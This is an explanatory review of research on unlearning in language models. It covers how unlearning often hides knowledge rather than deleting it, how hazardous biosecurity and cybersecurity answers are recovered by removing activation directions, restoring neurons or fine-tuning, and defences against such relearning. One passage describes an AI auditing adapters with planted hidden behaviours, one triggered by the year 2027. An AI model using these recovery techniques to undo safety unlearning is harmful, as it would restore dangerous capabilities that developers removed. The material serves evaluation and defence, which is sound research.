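Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after unlearning to see how it hid the answers. In this kind of model, each neuron uses its input to compute a number a, called its activation, and adds a · w to the signal passed between layers. The vector w is fixed for each neuron, so researchers can work out which words the neuron makes more or less likely.

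Researchers had largely given up on studying single neurons because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

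Ifeng describes two mechanisms in the unlearned models. The first resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text in general, which causes some of the model's neurons to disrupt the rest of the computation. The methods that lowered multiple-choice scores the most appear to work this way.

The second mechanism blocks the answer near the output. It appeared after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, a method designed to resist later fine-tuning. The model seemed to reach the answer about halfway through its layers and suppress it in the last few. Unlearning did this by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text. Their activations were 3 to 50 times higher than before unlearning, and hundreds of times higher in some cases after TAR.

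These mechanisms may help explain which kinds of further training bring knowledge back. Training on a text mainly changes the weights attached to neurons that are active on it. If the neurons that block the answer are active on all text, training on almost anything can weaken them. If they respond only to cybersecurity text, they would stay nearly unchanged during training on ordinary text. This fits Dang and colleagues' failure to restore hazardous knowledge by training on Wikipedia articles. Nobody has yet tracked the same neurons through a relearning run to check this explanation.

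### Removing the interference

If a model only hides an answer, it should be possible to remove whatever hides it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on work from the summer of 2024, soon after RMU appeared, explains that the method mostly floods the model's internal signal with "junk" when the text is hazardous. The researchers found a simple way to clear the junk while the model runs. This made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous subjects and restored a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

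The missing part may be gone from the weights, or the clearing may have left some junk behind or removed useful signals with it. The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on how much knowledge RMU left in place. The result also fits the first mechanism in the newer work, since the junk appears only in certain contexts.

Shone and Dunlap ran a similar test on models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' internal signals in a shared direction. According to Ifeng, removing this direction raised the share of cases in which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The probability test alone would have suggested that these models had lost most of the material.

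The direction is very unlikely to have contained the answers, because it was the same for all the questions and the researchers removed it without adding anything. A model that had lost the facts would have no way to rank so many right answers first after the change. Tests that only remove something from a model are therefore easier to interpret, and they satisfy the principle of minimal information injection.

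In another test, the researchers returned some neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed right answers ranked first again. Ifeng reports that they restored only a few dozen neurons in several models, one of which has about 460,000. This resembles activation patching, in which researchers copy part of the internal state from one run or model into another and check whether the output changes.

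If copying parts of the original model into the unlearned model restores an answer, that answer may come from the copied parts rather than from knowledge left in the unlearned model. Copying every neuron, for example, would recreate the original model and show nothing about the unlearned one. The evidence for remaining knowledge is stronger when researchers copy very little and the same small part restores many separate facts.

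By that standard, a few dozen neurons is a strong result. For 15 of 18 facts in the companion study, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons before a model got the fact wrong, according to Ifeng. If a single fact typically depends on that many neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to contain several facts. It is more likely that the neurons stopped blocking answers stored elsewhere. But this comparison assumes that the unlearned models store facts in much the same way as the model in the companion study, and only "some" answers came back.

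The removal experiment also illustrates what real deletion might look like. When the researchers disabled the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. A retrained control might well make the same kind of guess, but a developer can also train a model to give wrong answers about facts it still holds.

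### A search that found nothing

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether some unlearned models had only learned to refuse. Refusal often depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and a model usually stops refusing when researchers remove that direction. Removing it should have restored the models' answers if unlearning had only taught them to refuse, but it did not.

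Only one model, unlearned with an RMU variant called ILU-RMU, could be tested properly. Removing the refusal direction did not raise its accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points. Removing control directions also had no effect.

The result is convincing evidence that refusal did not hide the answers in this model. The experiment did not test for other obstacles, such as the junk that ordinary RMU adds. In the remaining models, it could not test refusal either. After RMU, removing the direction stopped only some of the refusals. A model trained to say "I don't know" already complied with most harmful requests, so it had few refusals to remove. Gradient difference and NPO had damaged the models too badly for their results to be interpreted.

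### Reading activations with probes

A tester can also look for knowledge in the activations without changing them. *Suppression is not Deletion* does this for models that write code. Developers may want such a model to unlearn outdated functions after a software library replaces them. The paper introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, which has six kinds of test, from direct prompts to linear probes on each layer, and uses it to test four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent with a retain term. The probes could still distinguish outdated functions from current ones.

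This shows that the activations contain information about which functions are outdated, but not that the model could still write code with them, which requires knowing each function's name, inputs and purpose. A probe is itself a small trained model, so it can learn the distinction from its own training examples. If a probe did equally well on a model that never saw the outdated functions, its accuracy would not be evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

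Failing to detect knowledge with a probe doesn't prove that it was removed. Li and colleagues found almost none when they probed a model after RMU, but later removing the noise that RMU adds to the model's activations brought much of it back.

### How far the representations have moved

Instead of looking for one fact, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* measures how much unlearning changes a model's activations overall. It runs the same texts through the model before and after unlearning and compares the results layer by layer, using several measures:

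- **PCA similarity** compares the main directions in which the activations vary.
- **PCA shift** measures how far the activations have moved as a group. The mean PCA distance summarizes the drift in a single number.
- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** compares how the texts relate to one another in the two sets of activations.
- **Fisher information** tracks how sensitive the model's loss is to its weights.

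The usual linear form of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The rows of X and Y are the two models' activations for each text, with the average subtracted. A value of 1 means the texts have the same arrangement in both models, apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale.

Using more than one measure helps because each responds to different kinds of change. For example, if unlearning adds the same large vector to every activation, the PCA shift is large, but CKA stays at exactly 1 because it subtracts the average activation, which removes the added vector. The activations still contain everything that distinguished one text from another, although the later layers may no longer be able to use it.

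The paper relates these measures to four regimes of forgetting. If E is a model's score on a task, the drop after unlearning is Δᵤ = E(original) − E(unlearned), and the drop that remains after brief relearning is Δᵣ = E(original) − E(relearned). Forgetting is catastrophic if Δᵤ is large on retained tasks as well as forgotten ones, and reversible if Δᵣ on the forgotten tasks is close to zero.

| | Retained abilities survive | Retained abilities collapse |
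|---|---|---|
| **Relearning restores the forgotten data** | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| **Relearning does not restore it** | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) | Irreversible, catastrophic |

In tests on Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B with several unlearning methods, a single deletion request usually produced mild, reversible forgetting. With many requests, gradient ascent and training on random labels often made performance collapse on everything, but relearning restored it. More aggressive settings made the collapse permanent. One case seemed irreversible without being catastrophic, and the researchers present it as a possible guide for better methods.

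They also explain how scores can collapse while the representations remain largely intact. A small change near the logits, the values from which a model computes its output probabilities, can disrupt every answer even though the earlier layers still work much as before. The second mechanism Shone and Dunlap found, in which late layers block an answer that earlier layers have computed, fits this account.

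Measures of overall drift are still poor evidence about any particular fact. CKA compares activations across many texts at once, so a model could lose one person's phone number without visibly changing the score. A large drift does not show that a fact is gone either, because RMU is designed to move the activations for hazardous text a long way, and much of the knowledge survives. The measures are better at showing whether a model as a whole is damaged beyond repair. A tester cannot assign a model to one of the four regimes from its activations alone, because the regimes depend on relearning.

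### How much a failed search is worth

A test that fails to recover unlearned knowledge without retraining can be very misleading, because relearning may still recover it. In the reversible, catastrophic regime of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, prompting and quantization both failed to restore the scores, and only relearning succeeded. The paper explains that prompting and quantization change the weights little or not at all, so they cannot repair the lost representations.

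This finding comes from models that had also lost their general abilities. A model that can barely answer any question will not output a deleted fact, whether or not its weights encode it. Gupta and colleagues worked with models that could still answer ordinary questions, and rephrased questions often recovered the deleted facts. A tester should therefore check that the model can still answer unrelated questions before drawing a conclusion from a failed prompt.

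Another useful check is to run the same test on models known to be hiding something. Shone and Dunlap did this for hidden behaviours rather than unlearned facts, and Ifeng gives the results. They collected 68 low-rank adapters, 58 of which carried a hidden behaviour. Some gave clues to a secret word but never revealed it. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 models three times without knowing how they had been trained.

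The auditor identified the behaviour in 40% of cases when it could see only the outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed it, and 75% when it also had readings from the neurons. In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model to bring up Israeli food only in the year 2027. No audit prompt mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

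Rates like these make it possible to estimate what a failed search is worth. Suppose that an unlearned model has an even chance of still encoding a fact, and that a test finds the fact in 40% of models that encode it and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the fact is still there falls only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If a fact has a 50% chance of remaining in the weights, and a test would extract it 75% of the time when it is there, a failed test lowers that chance to 20%. The real rates for unlearned knowledge may be quite different, and repeating the test with similar prompts adds little evidence, because whatever blocks one prompt can block the others. Failing to extract a fact is some evidence that it is gone, but does not show that the weights no longer encode it.

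## How should a relearning test be designed and read?

A relearning test has to separate what the model learned from the test's own training from what it still knew after unlearning. Training on a forgotten fact teaches the model that fact, so it may answer correctly afterwards even if unlearning had removed it. A tester can address this by training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others, or by giving the same training to a control model retrained without the forgotten facts and comparing how much each learns. Low scores also need checking, because unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can't relearn anything.

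Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, for example, tested relearning in their BLADE models by training them for one pass on the whole forget set at a single learning rate. A model that had never seen the TOFU authors would also have learned some of the answers from that training.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) object that counting the steps until a fact returns lacks a reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps, we can't tell from that number alone whether the weights still encoded it or the model learned it again quickly. Some unlearning methods also aim to slow fine-tuning, which can make facts seem to have been removed when the weights still encode them.

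### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If θ is the trained weights, Y the right answer and U the unlearning procedure, U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training.

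Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They collect facts that a model cannot work out from one another and split them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer unlearns both sets. The tester then trains the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. This training should teach the model nothing about V, but it pushes the model to answer questions about the unlearned facts again. If unlearning hid both sets in the same way, accuracy on V should recover along with accuracy on T.

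They built four datasets, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V:

- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- The MMLU questions cover ten subject areas chosen to share little information. Four areas formed T, one formed V, and the other five were the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, without the near-duplicates and the questions that test a skill.
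- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The models unlearned plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger allowed unlearning to reduce accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They retrained at six learning rates covering a 32-fold range, for up to six passes, and kept the best result. Their score is

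recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

On the three datasets of knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Deeb and Roger summarize this as recovering 88% of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula uses the accuracy of the original model after it has also trained on T. Practice with the question format therefore helps both models, and its effect largely cancels out.

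Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate because it is a ratio of two accuracies. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random has a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 57.2%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the rate to about 80%, which still means most of the knowledge survived.

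Several later papers adopted this split. Xiao and colleagues used it to test unlearning along minor components, and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* extended the retraining from six passes to 100. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trains on only 10% or 30% of the forget set and tests on the rest. It uses three learning rates, takes the highest score during retraining, and averages three runs. *Unlearning That Lasts* gave models similar access to part of the forget set and found that those unlearned with its own method recovered little beyond the facts supplied.

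### Where the split can mislead

The design fails if training on T helps a model answer V even when the model has no stored knowledge of V. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the authors in TOFU. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known the answers. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions still rose significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset, though practice at multiple-choice questions may also have helped.

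A tester can detect this problem by running the same split on a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger did this for Random Birthdays and reached at most 31.2% accuracy, not far above chance.

Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tended to need fewer samples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. If a model unlearned whole documents, a tester who uses only multiple-choice questions for relearning may therefore underestimate how easily the knowledge returns.

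A reader of Roger's post about the work, *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm*, raised another objection. Even if someone could perfectly cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the cut might leave a "giant HP-shaped hole", and a little training on the books could then help the model recover the rest. Roger replied that if the hole were easy to turn back into the facts, he would have little confidence that a misuser could not do the same. The definition of removal supports this reply for independent facts. If the shape of the hole helps a model choose 1948 over 1949, the weights still contain information about the answer. In a novel, though, one fact often suggests another, so the model could recover some facts by inference.

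The results for Random Birthdays changed after Deeb and Roger corrected an error in the dataset. In the first version, some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining brought the forgotten answers back. They found the duplicates because of a conference reviewer's question. With the corrected dataset, the recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is barely above the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of them reached.

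Unlearning may therefore remove facts learned in fine-tuning more easily than facts learned in a model's original training. If so, results on TOFU, whose facts about authors are also invented, could make a method look more durable than it would be on hazardous knowledge. Another reader suggested that the model had memorized each random birthday in isolation, so training on some could not restore the others. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that the dates in Years are also fairly isolated, yet came back.

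A stress test gives some reason to trust the low recovery. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on them was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on T. The test can therefore find hidden birthdays, at least when the same layers suppress all of them.

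If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might leave V hidden. Roger describes a more extreme possibility, in which a model recalls hazardous information only when the prompt contains a secret password. If fine-tuning could not make the model recall the information without the password, a tester would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

### Giving a control the same training

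A retrained control is more useful when the forgotten facts are related, as in a novel. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) use one in *OpenUnlearning* to judge unlearning metrics. They train the unlearned models and the control, which saw only the retain set, on the same forget data, then compare how fast each metric rises. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, scored 0.48 for robustness to relearning and 0.93 for robustness to quantization. The relearning score was low because many unlearned models regained the answers faster than the control learned them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that process both images and text, and gives the unlearned model and the control equal training budgets.

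An invented example shows how much the control can matter. Suppose that accuracy is 65% before unlearning, 30% after it and 58% after relearning. Without a control, recovery appears to be

(58 − 30) / (65 − 30) = 28/35 = 80%

Now suppose that a retrained control reaches 50% after the same training. A model can evidently score 50% without any surviving knowledge, so only the part above 50% is evidence of recovery:

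(58 − 50) / (65 − 50) = 8/15 = 53%

This is a better estimate, although it does not mean that exactly 53% of the facts survived. The 65% should also come from an original model given the same training, as in Deeb and Roger's formula. If that training raised the original model to 70%, recovery beyond the control would be 8/20, or 40%.

The subtraction also makes sampling error matter more. With 157 test questions, the 95% margin on the difference between two independently measured accuracies of this size is about 11 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With WMDP's 1,273 biosecurity questions, the margin is about 4 points. Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the margin.

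Recovery beyond the control can be negative. In the example, it would be −33% if the relearned model reached only 45%. *UNO* (2025) reports that, after relearning, every unlearned image generator trained on handwritten digits produced the forgotten class less often than the control did, while every one trained on faces produced it more often. These figures come from single runs of 50 training steps. A score below the control's means that the model learns the material unusually slowly, perhaps because unlearning damaged it. It doesn't indicate extra forgetting, because the control has nothing left to forget.

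For knowledge from the original training, where a retrained control is rarely available, the split into T and V is the more practical design.

### Low recovery from weak forgetting

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) defines recovery as accuracy after retraining minus accuracy after unlearning. On this measure, an unlearning method that removes no knowledge can get a perfect score of zero.

Xiao and colleagues report the same difference along with both accuracies, so readers can see where an improvement comes from. On the cybersecurity questions, adding their method to MLP Breaking with CIR cut the rise during relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of this improvement came from lower accuracy after relearning (31.6% instead of 37.2%), and the rest came from higher accuracy before it (25.9% instead of 20.2%). Guessing gives 25%, so the difference in starting accuracy is weak evidence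 of how well either model had forgotten.

### How a ruined model passes as a resistant one

A model that can no longer answer any question will also show little recovery. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to identify such models by measuring how unlearning changed their sensitivity to different kinds of text. Their measure, Concept Fisher (CoFi), uses Fisher information, F, which LoKU also uses to pick out important weights:

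CoFi shift = ‖F(original) − F(unlearned)‖ / ‖F(original)‖ × 100%

They compute the shift on the forget text, on harmless text from the same field, and on general text from Wikipedia. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, they classify the update as a "no-op", meaning it changed almost nothing. They call an update globally destructive if the shift on general text is more than 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. They divide the remaining updates by whether the forget text or the harmless text shifted more.

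Ataee and Triantafillou retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each made with a different method, on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. Four of these models show the main patterns. The original model scored 69.8% on the biosecurity questions and 65.7% on the general test. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer to another.

| Method | CoFi shift, forget text | CoFi shift, general text | General accuracy after unlearning | Biosecurity accuracy, before → after relearning |
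|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV, a no-op here | 0.03% | 0.23% | 65.7% | 70.5% → 70.5% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 0.24% | 64.7% | 32.9% → 69.4% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.22% | 64.1% | 64.1% → 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.26% | 26.8% | 24.7% → 24.7% |

Neither the RSV model nor the gradient-ascent model shows any recovery, because the RSV model had never lost the knowledge and the gradient-ascent model scored near chance on everything. The RMU model had lost much of the knowledge with little harm to its general accuracy, and relearning restored almost all of it. Its cybersecurity accuracy also rose from 25.9% to 44.1%, close to the original 44.2%.

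Across the eleven models, the CoFi shift on the forget text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the percentage points recovered. But a model can recover only what it has lost, so this correlation may largely reflect how much each model had forgotten. Models unlearned with the five methods that changed the model without ruining it regained between 95% and 110% of their lost accuracy, averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity. Of these five, the DPO model recovered the fewest points because it had forgotten the least. A large CoFi shift is therefore a poor guide to how long forgetting will last, and Ataee and Triantafillou warn against treating it as a certificate of removal.

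The shift on general text is more useful as a sign of collapse, although an ordinary test of general ability shows much the same thing. Collapse may also be temporary. Gradient ascent also made Zephyr-7B collapse, but the same relearning raised that model's accuracy by 16.5 points. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single training setting, and a longer run might have restored more of the collapsed models. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material had dropped to 25%, their longer retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of dates.

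### A protocol for relearning tests

Before relearning, a tester should split the forgotten facts into T and V and check that training on T does not raise accuracy on V in a model that lacks the knowledge. To compare unlearning methods fairly, the tester should also make sure that each method damages the model by the same amount. The CIR experiments did this by stopping each unlearning run once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by a set amount. Teaching every model a few unrelated invented facts would also help. If an unlearned model learns these at a normal speed, its failure to relearn the forgotten facts is much stronger evidence that unlearning removed them.

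The unlearned model, the original model and the control should all train for the same number of steps, with the same number of examples per step. BLUR's comparison was flawed because it matched the number of passes over training sets of different sizes. The tester should record accuracy throughout training and report both the best and final values, because recovery can peak early and then fade.

Choosing the best result tends to overstate accuracy. Six learning rates, each tested after six passes, give 36 readings. If a model guessed on 157 questions and the readings were independent, the highest would overstate its accuracy by about 7 points. Readings from the same run are closely related, so the real error is smaller, but it may explain part of the 31.2% accuracy on birthdays the model had never seen. A tester can avoid this error by choosing the settings on half of V and reporting accuracy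 on the other half.

A relearning test needs to include several learning rates. Deeb and Roger searched widely over training settings when they tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. The test should also include both adapters and full fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. According to Roger's post, TAR, another method meant to resist fine-tuning, fails when the attacker uses a low-rank adapter.

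Each setting needs several random seeds, preferably with different splits into T and V. Three learning rates, two kinds of training and three seeds make 18 runs per model, or 54 with the original model and the control. A tester without enough compute for this could search with one seed, then run more seeds only for the settings that recovered the most.

After repeated deletions, every past request needs its own T, V and score. The tester can train on T from the latest request and test on V from each earlier one, which would show whether one person's data can bring back another's. A company may not be allowed to keep a real person's records for these tests, but it could add records of invented people to the training data, delete them in the same batches as real requests, and keep the questions about them.

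## Which methods hold up best under further training?

The best evidence of lasting forgetting comes from networks that start with new random weights. A developer can train such a network to imitate an unlearned model, or can filter the unwanted material out of the training data beforehand, but either approach takes most or all of the compute needed to train a new model. Methods that change an existing model need less compute. In published tests they often slowed recovery considerably, but more knowledge returned as the further training became longer or stronger, and many of these tests used only 60 samples or 100 steps. This group also includes paraphrasing the forget set, unlearning along minor components and pushing the weights away from their original values, while orthogonal projection constrains only the developer's own later updates.

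### Flattening the loss around the unlearned model

Relearning is quick when a small change to the weights can reverse the unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore train a model so that even the most damaging small change leaves the material forgotten. If θ stands for the weights and δ for a change no longer than ρ, they minimize

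max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where the maximum is over all such δ. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) approximates the worst δ by one step of length ρ along the gradient g of the forget loss. To a first approximation this adds ρ‖g‖ to the forget loss, so training favours regions where that loss is flat.

The researchers added SAM to NPO on Zephyr-7B, then retrained the model on samples from WMDP's biosecurity forget set. They measured unlearning effectiveness as 1 minus accuracy, so a score of 0.37 means the model answers 63% of the questions correctly. The original model answers about 64% correctly, and random guessing would get 25%.

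| Relearning data | Accuracy, NPO | Accuracy, NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 samples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% |

SAM protected the model well against training on 20 samples, but a single pass over 60 samples restored about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging it over random changes to the weights, ended at 57% to 60%. The original model scores about 58% on MMLU. NPO alone lowered this to 44%, and adding SAM lowered it to 42%. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends SAM-based unlearning to models that process images as well as text.

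Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, flatten the loss that an attacker would minimize. Earlier work tried to slow attackers by raising that loss's condition number κ, the ratio of its strongest curvature to its weakest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a suitable step size satisfies

(distance to the optimum after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (starting distance)²

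With κ = 1,000, the right-hand side is still 90% of its starting value after 100 steps. But this is only an upper limit, and training can go much faster if the gradients are large. Their method, BECON, therefore raises κ and also penalizes

L_attack(θ) − L_attack(θ − ρ · g/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the attacker's loss, and the penalty is the progress an attacker would make in one small step. SAM's penalty has the same form but uses the gradient of the forget loss. With NPO, that gradient shrinks as the model forgets, so the forget loss can be flat where the attacker's loss is still steep.

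Unlearning in Zephyr-7B held up better under relearning when BECON was added to NPO. After relearning from 60 samples, the model scored 36% with BECON and NPO and 63% with NPO alone, which correspond to unlearning effectiveness of 0.64 and 0.37. After three passes of relearning, the scores were 26% and 51%. NPO reached 63% in Fan and colleagues' three-pass test, so the two groups' attacks were probably not equally strong.

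A longer test on a different task suggests that this protection would wear off. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, applied BECON, and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers. The share of harmful replies was 1.0% after 5 passes, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. Two competing defences were at about 55% after 100 passes. Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 also increased BECON's share from 1.0% to 54.8%. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

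Their theory assumes plain gradient descent, in which small gradients mean small steps. These attacks used AdamW, which takes steps of roughly constant size even where gradients are small, so it can cross a narrow flat region quickly. The immunized Llama model also lost 4.6 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 3.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only 0.5 points on MMLU.

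### Surviving unrelated fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a published model want it to do something new and aren't trying to recover forgotten material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, show that this kind of fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. They fine-tuned unlearned Zephyr-7B models on six unrelated tasks, including school mathematics, news classification and film reviews, until performance on each task levelled off. Averaged over three points in training and all six tasks, biosecurity accuracy after RMU rose from 32% to 58%. Dang and colleagues saw much less recovery when they trained RMU variants on Wikipedia, which had served as retain data.

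Their remedy, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

L_unlearn(θ) + λ · (∂L_task(w · θ)/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

The task loss comes from one unrelated dataset, usually the mathematics problems, and w is a hypothetical factor that scales the model's predictions. The penalty is zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the task loss. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to be optimal in several training environments at once, so that further training in any of them changes it little.

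Average accuracy after the six kinds of fine-tuning was 35% with ILU and 58% without it. The models learned the new tasks about equally well (82.3% against 82.4%), and ILU didn't change MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning. The difference was clearest on the news articles in MUSE. NPO reduced the verbatim recall score from 58.4 to 2.5, but training on pronoun puzzles raised it back to 57.3. With ILU, the score stayed at 0 after the same training.

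It is not obvious why such a mild condition works, since the penalty constrains a single scaling factor while fine-tuning can change billions of weights. Wang and colleagues describe the result geometrically. Fine-tuning moved the NPO model partly back along the path that unlearning had taken (a cosine of −0.41, where −1 would be straight back), but it moved the ILU model almost at right angles to that path (0.09). This description does not explain how the penalty produces the result.

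Training on the forget set itself was harder to resist. One pass over 60 samples raised accuracy from 32% to 64% with RMU alone, from 32% to 46% with ILU added, and from 34% to 40% with SAM added. ILU is therefore better seen as protection against accidental relearning. Adding it to NPO raised training time on Llama-3-8B from 15 to 118 minutes. TAR, which simulates attacks during unlearning, resisted unrelated fine-tuning as well as ILU on average but took more than five days.

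### Rehearsing the attack without blocking new learning

A model can resist relearning simply because it has become bad at learning anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, try to avoid this side effect. Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), takes a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning and adds a defensive adapter. Each round of training has three steps:

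1. A temporary adapter relearns the forgotten answers on a copy of the defended model, and the researchers record the weight change Δ at several points.
2. They add the same Δ to the defended model and to a frozen copy of the unlearned model that has no defence.
3. They train the defensive adapter so that, with Δ in place, the defended model still fails on the forget set but matches the frozen copy on retained data.

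Earlier defences checked retained abilities by comparing the defended model, with the update Δ applied, to a reference model without it. Suppose Δ would raise the probability of a word in some retained text from 0.5 to 0.6 in both models. The earlier comparison penalizes the defended model for this harmless change, which trains it to resist change in general. Applying Δ to the reference model too removes this penalty. After training, the researchers briefly fine-tune several saved versions on news classification, keep one that learns well, and merge its defensive adapter into the weights.

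In one test, Qwen3-4B unlearned two TOFU authors and was then retrained on about a tenth of the 40 forgotten questions. Scores are the highest word overlap on the remaining questions across several learning rates and training lengths. The original model scored 92. Retraining raised the score from 20 to 45 after gradient difference alone, but only from 19 to 25 when UMU was added. With 30% of the questions, the UMU model reached 30. UMU also improved retained answers, from 90 to 94, and accuracy on news classification after fine-tuning, from 84.0% to 86.7%. A version that used the old copy as its reference resisted relearning about as well, but reached only 81.6% on news classification.

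UMU helped RMU less. Relearning on about four questions restored nearly all the unlearned knowledge in RMU alone, raising its score to 89, and the score still reached 53 with UMU. NPO alone stayed at 19 after relearning, so it needed little help. Adding SAM to NPO made the result slightly worse (23), whereas Fan and colleagues found that SAM helped on WMDP. Relearning on so few questions may be too weak a test to show SAM's effect.

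Li and colleagues did not compare these scores with a retrained control given the same relearning. Such a control would pick up some of TOFU's phrasing, so the rise from 19 to 25 may not reflect any recovery. A low score does not prove removal either. In their second benchmark, which asks multiple-choice questions about real people, every unlearned model scored 0%. This is worse than guessing, so the models must either have avoided the right option or failed to give a valid answer. Since UMU trains a model to cancel relearned answers, it seems more likely to make knowledge harder to recover than to remove it.

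### Unlearning in layers

The next method changes the order in which a model forgets. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that blocks the whole forget set, so that relearning a part of the set switches it off everywhere. They split the forget set at random into folds and unlearn these in stages:

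| Stage | Unlearn | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C and general data |
| 2 | A and B | C and general data |
| 3 | A, B and C | General data |

In the first stage, the model has to block A without blocking B or C, so it cannot use a shared mechanism. The second stage adds a block that covers A and B, and the third adds one that covers A, B and C. Relearning C should then remove only the third block and leave A and B hidden, while relearning A should remove all three blocks.

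In a toy classifier that had unlearned two groups of points, relearning the second group restored 93% accuracy on the first after ordinary unlearning, but only 30% after Layered Unlearning. The researchers then tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP by retraining it on one fold, using either multiple-choice questions or raw text, and recording the best accuracy on each of the other folds.

| Relearned → tested | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
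|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| C → B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| B → C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |
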